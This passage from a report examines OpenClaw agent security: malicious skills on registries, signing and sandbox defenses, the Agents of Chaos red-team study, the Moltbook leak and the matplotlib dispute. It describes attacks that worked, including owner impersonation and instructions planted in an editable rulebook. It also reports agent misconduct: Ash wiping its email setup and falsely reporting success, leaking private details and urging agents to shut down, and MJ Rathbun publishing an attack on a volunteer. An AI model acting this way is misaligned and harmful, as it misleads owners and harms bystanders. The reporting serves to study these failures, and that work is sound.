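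The largest numbers from that summer come from another registry, skills.sh, owned by the software company Vercel. Attackers there copied popular skills, waited until people had installed the copies, and then added instructions to steal passwords and keys. One family of these skills reached 1.7 million installations, though TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* notes that these were not all by different users. Vercel and Microsoft removed the skills, but anyone who had installed one still had to delete it from their computer.

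Another campaign, which began in July, used fake copies of popular skills to install a password stealer on Windows computers. In *Fake Claude Code skills install a Windows password stealer*, Zahn found one of these copies still listed on skills.sh after it had passed three security scans. ClawHub may have a better record than skills.sh, but the same researchers have not examined both in the same way.

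### Signing skills and watching them run

Koc and colleagues propose that ClawHub sign each skill after checking it. A digital signature is a code that anyone can verify but only the holder of a secret key can produce. If someone alters even one letter of a signed skill, the signature no longer matches, and OpenClaw could refuse to install the altered copy. If publishers also signed their own skills, they would be harder to impersonate.

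But a signature does not make a skill safe. ClawHub would have signed the TradingView skill that its audit passed. A signature also doesn't cover anything a skill downloads later, so money-radar's publisher could have kept changing the product list without invalidating the signature.

Running a skill before approving it can catch some problems that reading it misses. Zenity (2026), the security company that investigated skills.sh, offers a free service that gives a skill to a real agent in a sandbox, with fake passwords and files as bait. The service records which websites the agent contacts, which files it opens and which programs it installs. If a weather skill opens the fake passwords, that shows it is malicious, whatever its description says.

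Koc and colleagues agree that this is the most accurate kind of check, but consider it hard to afford for a whole registry. The computing time alone might be manageable. Assuming five minutes per skill, a figure chosen only for illustration, 100 machines could test all 67,453 skills in a little over two days. But the agents would also need a language model throughout, and one run may not be enough, because a malicious skill could appear harmless until a certain date or until the user asks a particular question. The attackers on skills.sh waited for installations before attacking, so a registry would have to repeat the test after every update, and occasionally between updates.

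The other option is to monitor skills on the user's own machine. Unit 42 recommends comparing the websites a skill contacts with those its documentation mentions. Li and colleagues' criticism of the format suggests a stricter rule under which each skill must list the files and websites it needs and the agent's software blocks everything else. The fake weather tool could then have fetched a forecast but not read OpenClaw's API keys. OpenClaw's sandbox can already restrict a whole agent, but separate limits for each skill would let the owner keep a powerful agent without giving every add-on the same power.

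None of this would have stopped ClawHavoc's trick on Macs when users pasted the command into the terminal themselves, because the agent's software does not control what its owner types. ClawHub's rules now forbid install commands that hide what they run, and a scanner can search skills for such commands. The TradingView skills avoided that kind of search by keeping the command on a separate website.

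## OpenClaw agents among other people: Agents of Chaos, Moltbook and the matplotlib dispute

A malicious skill mainly harms the person who installs it. But OpenClaw agents also send emails, post on websites and offer code to other people's projects, so they can harm people who never chose to use one. *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) notes that researchers distinguish threats to an agent from threats through an agent. OpenClaw's rule of one trusted person per agent limits who can give the agent orders, but it does much less to protect strangers who receive the agent's emails or appear in its posts.

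### Six agents and twenty researchers

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-week test in February 2026 in which twenty AI researchers tried to make six OpenClaw agents misbehave. Each agent had an email account and its own virtual machine, a simulated computer on a rented server, and researchers and other agents could talk to it on Discord. It could run any command and rewrite its own instructions. Four agents used the open-weight model Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had one owner, and nobody else who wrote to it had authority over it.

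The agents often obeyed strangers. Doug and Mira, the two Claude agents, ran commands and moved files for people who had no connection with their owner. When a researcher claimed to be in a hurry, another agent, Ash, gave him a list of 124 emails, most of which had nothing to do with him, and then the full text of nine.

Ash also overreacted to a request to delete one email. Natalie Shapira gave it a made-up password to keep secret and later asked it to delete the email that mentioned the password. Ash had no tool for deleting a single email, so it proposed resetting its whole email account. It asked for confirmation from Shapira, who did not own the account. Ash then wiped its email software's settings and reported success, although the message was still in the mailbox on the provider's website. Its owner wrote "You broke my toy" and had to set up the email again.

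In another case, Ash had named six researchers in a public post without asking them, and one of them complained. Ash removed the names from its memory files and showed the researcher what it had deleted, but the researcher rejected every remedy as inadequate, and Ash finally agreed to leave the server. It then refused to help other people until its owner told it to stay.

Two agents also got into a conversation after a stranger told them to keep answering each other. According to the paper, it lasted at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens. The duration is given as about one hour on the project's website, for which Shapira and colleagues had Claude Code check the paper against the logs. The shorter figure may be a correction, but the website has no explanation for the difference. Either way, the waste was small, since 60,000 tokens is roughly the length of a short novel.

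### What the agents resisted

Some attacks failed in one form and succeeded in another.

| Attacker's aim | What failed | What worked |
|---|---|---|
| Pose as the owner | Copying the owner's display name in a channel where the agent already knew the attacker's account | Copying it in a new private channel |
| Get a Social Security number | Asking for the number | Asking for the whole email that contained it |
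| Plant instructions | Encoded text, a picture of written commands, fake system tags | A shared rulebook that the attacker could edit later |

Discord gives every account a permanent number, and Ash used this number to detect the false name in the first channel. In the private channel, Ash relied on the name alone, and the impostor persuaded it to wipe its memory and instruction files and hand over administrator access.

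Shapira used the same trick after the two weeks were over. Posing as Ash's owner, she said that someone called Haman Harasha was trying to harm him and all Jews, and asked Ash to warn everybody. Within minutes, researchers were asking her about Ash's urgent email. The name is Hebrew for "Haman the wicked", a biblical villain, so the email probably damaged nobody's reputation, but it could have if she had used a real person's name.

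In the rulebook attack, a researcher suggested that he and Ash write a "constitution" for the Discord server. Ash saved a link to the document in its memory, and the researcher later added "holidays" on which agents had to behave in certain ways. On one holiday, Ash tried to persuade other agents to shut down. It also removed people the document listed as banned, and sent the link to another agent without being asked.

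The agents also had some successes. Ash rejected more than 14 variations of the fake system commands and would not forge the sender of an email, even when Shapira called it a harmless exercise. Jarvis, the agent that had disclosed the Social Security number, refused to alter a bank account number in a stored email. Doug refused a stranger's request to move a file, but Mira agreed to it. Doug then warned Mira that the stranger was probing them both, and Mira became more cautious.

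One success was partly luck. A researcher emailed Doug and Mira, claiming that he was their owner and that a thief had taken over his Discord account. They rightly did not believe him, but they checked his story by asking that same Discord account. If the story had been true, the thief would have given them the same answer.

Readers cannot calculate a failure rate from the study, because the team did not record every unsuccessful attack. Shapira and colleagues say they wanted only to show that such failures can happen. Readers also cannot use the study to rank the two models, because Ash, which used Kimi, appeared in half of the 16 cases.

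### Steinberger's reply

In a post on OpenClaw's blog, Peter Steinberger complained that the researchers had turned off the guardrails and then written as if ordinary users got the same result. He said they had also run the agents without a sandbox and let strangers talk to them, despite the rule that only one trusted person should do so. In his talk *State of the Claw*, he added that a team's agent should know only what everyone on the team is allowed to know.

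Much of this is fair. In the revised paper, Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that they gave the agents more access than the default settings do and did not follow OpenClaw's security recommendations. They now call their set-up "homebrewed". The recommended settings would have stopped strangers from giving Ash orders on Discord and prevented most of the harm to its owner.

But Steinberger's complaint that the agents had no sandbox is weaker. OpenClaw leaves its own sandbox off by default, and the virtual machines kept the agents away from the researchers' personal files, which is more protection than many users have.

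His rule also would not have prevented everything. Ash named the six researchers in an account of its own work, without a stranger tricking it into doing so. Another time, its owner asked for a post summarising the previous day, and Ash publicly revealed that someone had trusted it with a secret. Both times Ash misjudged what other people would want kept private, and an agent with only one trusted user could make the same mistake.

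The study therefore shows little about how often a carefully configured OpenClaw agent goes wrong, but it is good evidence that the models of February 2026 could not reliably distinguish whose orders to follow or what they could reveal to whom. Steinberger does not really dispute this, since the advice to owners in OpenClaw's own documentation is to assume that the model can be manipulated.

### Moltbook's open database

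Moltbook, a Reddit-style discussion site for AI agents, opened in January 2026. People were supposed to watch while their agents posted and voted. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, called the activity there "genuinely the most incredible sci-fi takeoff-adjacent thing" he had seen recently. According to Shapira and colleagues, 2.6 million agents registered in the first few weeks.

Moltbook's founder said publicly that AI had written all of the site's code. On 31 January, the security company Wiz found that anyone could read and change the site's entire database. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* explains that the site's pages contained a database key. That is normal for the service Moltbook used, as long as the developer sets rules about which records each visitor can see, but Moltbook had not set any.

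Moltbook's database exposed login keys for 1.5 million agents, which would have let anyone post as any of them. It also exposed about 35,000 email addresses and 4,060 private conversations between agents. Some of those conversations included credentials for other services, such as keys to OpenAI accounts, so Moltbook's mistake could also cost people money on those services.

The ability to change posts was potentially worse. Thousands of agents were reading the site, and some could run commands on their owners' computers. An attacker could have edited a popular post to include instructions for these agents. Wiz tested the flaw by changing one post, but did not report that anyone else had used it.

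Moltbook's team closed the holes just over three hours after Wiz's first message. The first repair protected the most sensitive records but still let outsiders edit posts. Wiz reported that separately, then found more exposed records. Jamieson O'Reilly, now OpenClaw's head of security, had discovered the underlying mistake independently.

### How much of Moltbook was people

The database also showed that only about 17,000 people owned the 1.5 million agents, an average of 88 each. Wiz concluded that Moltbook was largely "humans operating fleets of bots". The site had no limit on registrations, so a simple program could create millions of accounts. People could also post directly while pretending to be agents.

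The ratio shows that the number of agents was inflated, but not who wrote the posts. If one person had registered a million agents, for example, everybody else would have had about 29 each, and most of the million might never have posted anything. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh cites a better measure, an early Tsinghua University estimate that people posing as bots produced 54% of the activity. He says it is unclear whether these people wrote the posts themselves or told their agents what to write.

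This uncertainty affects research on the site. *From Agent-Only Social Networks to Autonomous Scientific Research* (2026) describes a study by Manik and Wang of 39,026 Moltbook posts, 18.4% of which contained language urging others to act. Other accounts were especially likely to answer such posts by reminding the author of the rules. These reminders would be encouraging if agents had written them unprompted, but nobody knows how many did. Manik and Wang identified the posts by matching words against a list, which cannot reliably distinguish a dangerous instruction from harmless advice.

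### The matplotlib dispute

Matplotlib is a free charting library for the Python programming language, maintained by volunteers. In February 2026 an OpenClaw agent named MJ Rathbun, using the account crabby-rathbun, submitted a small change to make the library faster. Scott Shambaugh, one of the volunteers, rejected it, and the agent soon published a 1,100-word attack on him. Willison (2026) noted that the agent replied to the rejection with a link to its post, which accused Shambaugh of prejudice.

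Matplotlib already required a person to be involved in every contribution, mainly to protect its volunteers from too much work. The volunteers had also reserved this task for beginners. Shambaugh had found the improvement himself and spent longer describing it than writing the code would have taken, so that a newcomer could learn from it. The volunteers later decided the improvement was too fragile to accept from anyone.

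The attack did some damage. Shambaugh estimates that about a quarter of the online comments he saw sided with the agent, usually when people had read its post before his. The news site Ars Technica then published an article with quotations that an AI had invented and attributed to him. It withdrew the article, and its reporter apologised. Shambaugh believes he limited the harm by publishing his own account on the day of the attack. That took hours, and many people would not have known how to do it.

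The person running MJ Rathbun eventually came forward, anonymously, and described the agent as a social experiment to see whether it could help scientific software. The operator had told it to find bugs, send in repairs and blog about its work, and usually answered its questions in five to ten words. One typical reply was "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication. (One line of the statement literally says "I did tell it what to say", presumably a slip for "did not".)

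Unlike ChaosGPT's owner, this operator had not openly asked for a malicious agent. The file that defined the agent's personality described it as a "scientific programming God" and contained instructions not to back down when it was right, but also not to be an "asshole". OpenClaw lets an agent edit this file, and the operator did not know when some of the more combative lines had appeared.

Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote the attack without instructions, a 20% chance that the operator ordered or approved it, and a 5% chance that no agent was involved. His best evidence is a record of the account's activity, which shows that it worked day and night for 59 hours and published the attack eight hours in. This makes it very unlikely that a person was doing everything by hand. But the operator would have needed only seconds to tell the agent to retaliate, and the operator's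 version of events can't be verified, so 20% may be too low.

### Who was responsible

Shapira and colleagues ask who was at fault when Ash wiped its email settings, but leave the question open. The candidates are the stranger who made the request, the agent itself, the owner who had set no access controls, OpenClaw's developers and the model's maker. The original paper suggests blaming the developers for giving the agent unrestricted access to commands, but the revised version says this was not the default. The researchers who set up the agents had chosen it, so they bore more of the responsibility in this case.

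The operator was also the person most responsible for MJ Rathbun. They could have asked to see each post before publication or switched the agent off, contrary to a comment from the agent's account that an operator can do little to correct an agent except add a note to its instructions. Instead, the operator told it to "act more professional" and left it running for six days after the attack. The agent ran on a separate virtual machine, which protected the operator's private data but not Shambaugh. He asked the operator to shut it down, and its GitHub account then became inactive.

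OpenClaw's developers bear some responsibility for the defaults. The standard personality file contains the lines "You're not a chatbot. You're becoming someone" and an invitation for the agent to change the file as it learns. If OpenClaw had held public posts by default until the operator read them, the operator would have had a chance to stop the attack, though someone who did not want to answer the agent's questions might have turned that setting off. Steinberger, replying to the Northeastern-led study, recommended better limits on who can use an agent, but these would not have protected Shambaugh.

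The model maker's responsibility is harder to assess because nobody has said publicly which model wrote the attack. The operator switched between models from several companies, so no single company could see everything the agent did. Responsibility is clearer in one of the study's cases. Quinn, an agent that used Kimi through Moonshot AI's own service, tried to summarise news about the jailed Hong Kong publisher Jimmy Lai, and the service cut off its answer with "unknown error". Neither Quinn's owner nor OpenClaw's developers caused this.

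Moltbook was at fault for its leak. Owners could not reasonably have known that the database was open, although they could have stopped their agents from sending passwords in private messages. Moltbook fixed the flaw quickly and thanked Wiz, which says it deleted the data it had collected.

Shambaugh wants laws that require agents to identify themselves, make their operators traceable and liable, and oblige websites to enforce these rules. Such laws would probably have made MJ Rathbun's operator more careful. They would do less to stop someone who runs an open model at home and signs up under a false name, for the same reason that BLOOM's licence could not stop an anonymous harasser. But careless operators may be much more common than malicious ones, and liability would give careless operators a reason to read what their agents publish.

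### Rules for contributions by agents

Matplotlib could reject MJ Rathbun's code under its existing rules, and it is unclear how many other projects changed their rules because of the dispute. AutoGPT accepts agents' code if it passes the project's checks. This more permissive approach suits a company with paid staff better than volunteers who set aside easy tasks to teach beginners.

Volunteers outside programming have faced the same problem as matplotlib's. 404 Media's *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles* describes an agent that wrote several Wikipedia articles. After editors banned it, the agent published blog posts complaining about them. Volunteers who enforce a ban on agents may therefore face some public abuse.

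Such bans are also hard to enforce. MJ Rathbun was easy to recognise as an agent because its profile featured the crabs and lobsters that OpenClaw users favour, but an agent with an ordinary name and photograph would be much less obvious. PC Gamer's *A human software engineer rejected an AI agent's code change request* reports that matplotlib also receives AI-written code that people have copied and submitted themselves, and reviewers may not be able to tell from the code whether the sender understands it.

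A project can at least ask contributors to explain their changes, or require a person to take responsibility for them. Volunteers run the actuarial exams, and Actuarial Review's *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution* raises the question of whether actuaries would quickly identify and discipline anyone who used an agent to take one. A profession that checks its members' identities probably could, but matplotlib accepts work from strangers on the internet, and MJ Rathbun's operator has never given a name.
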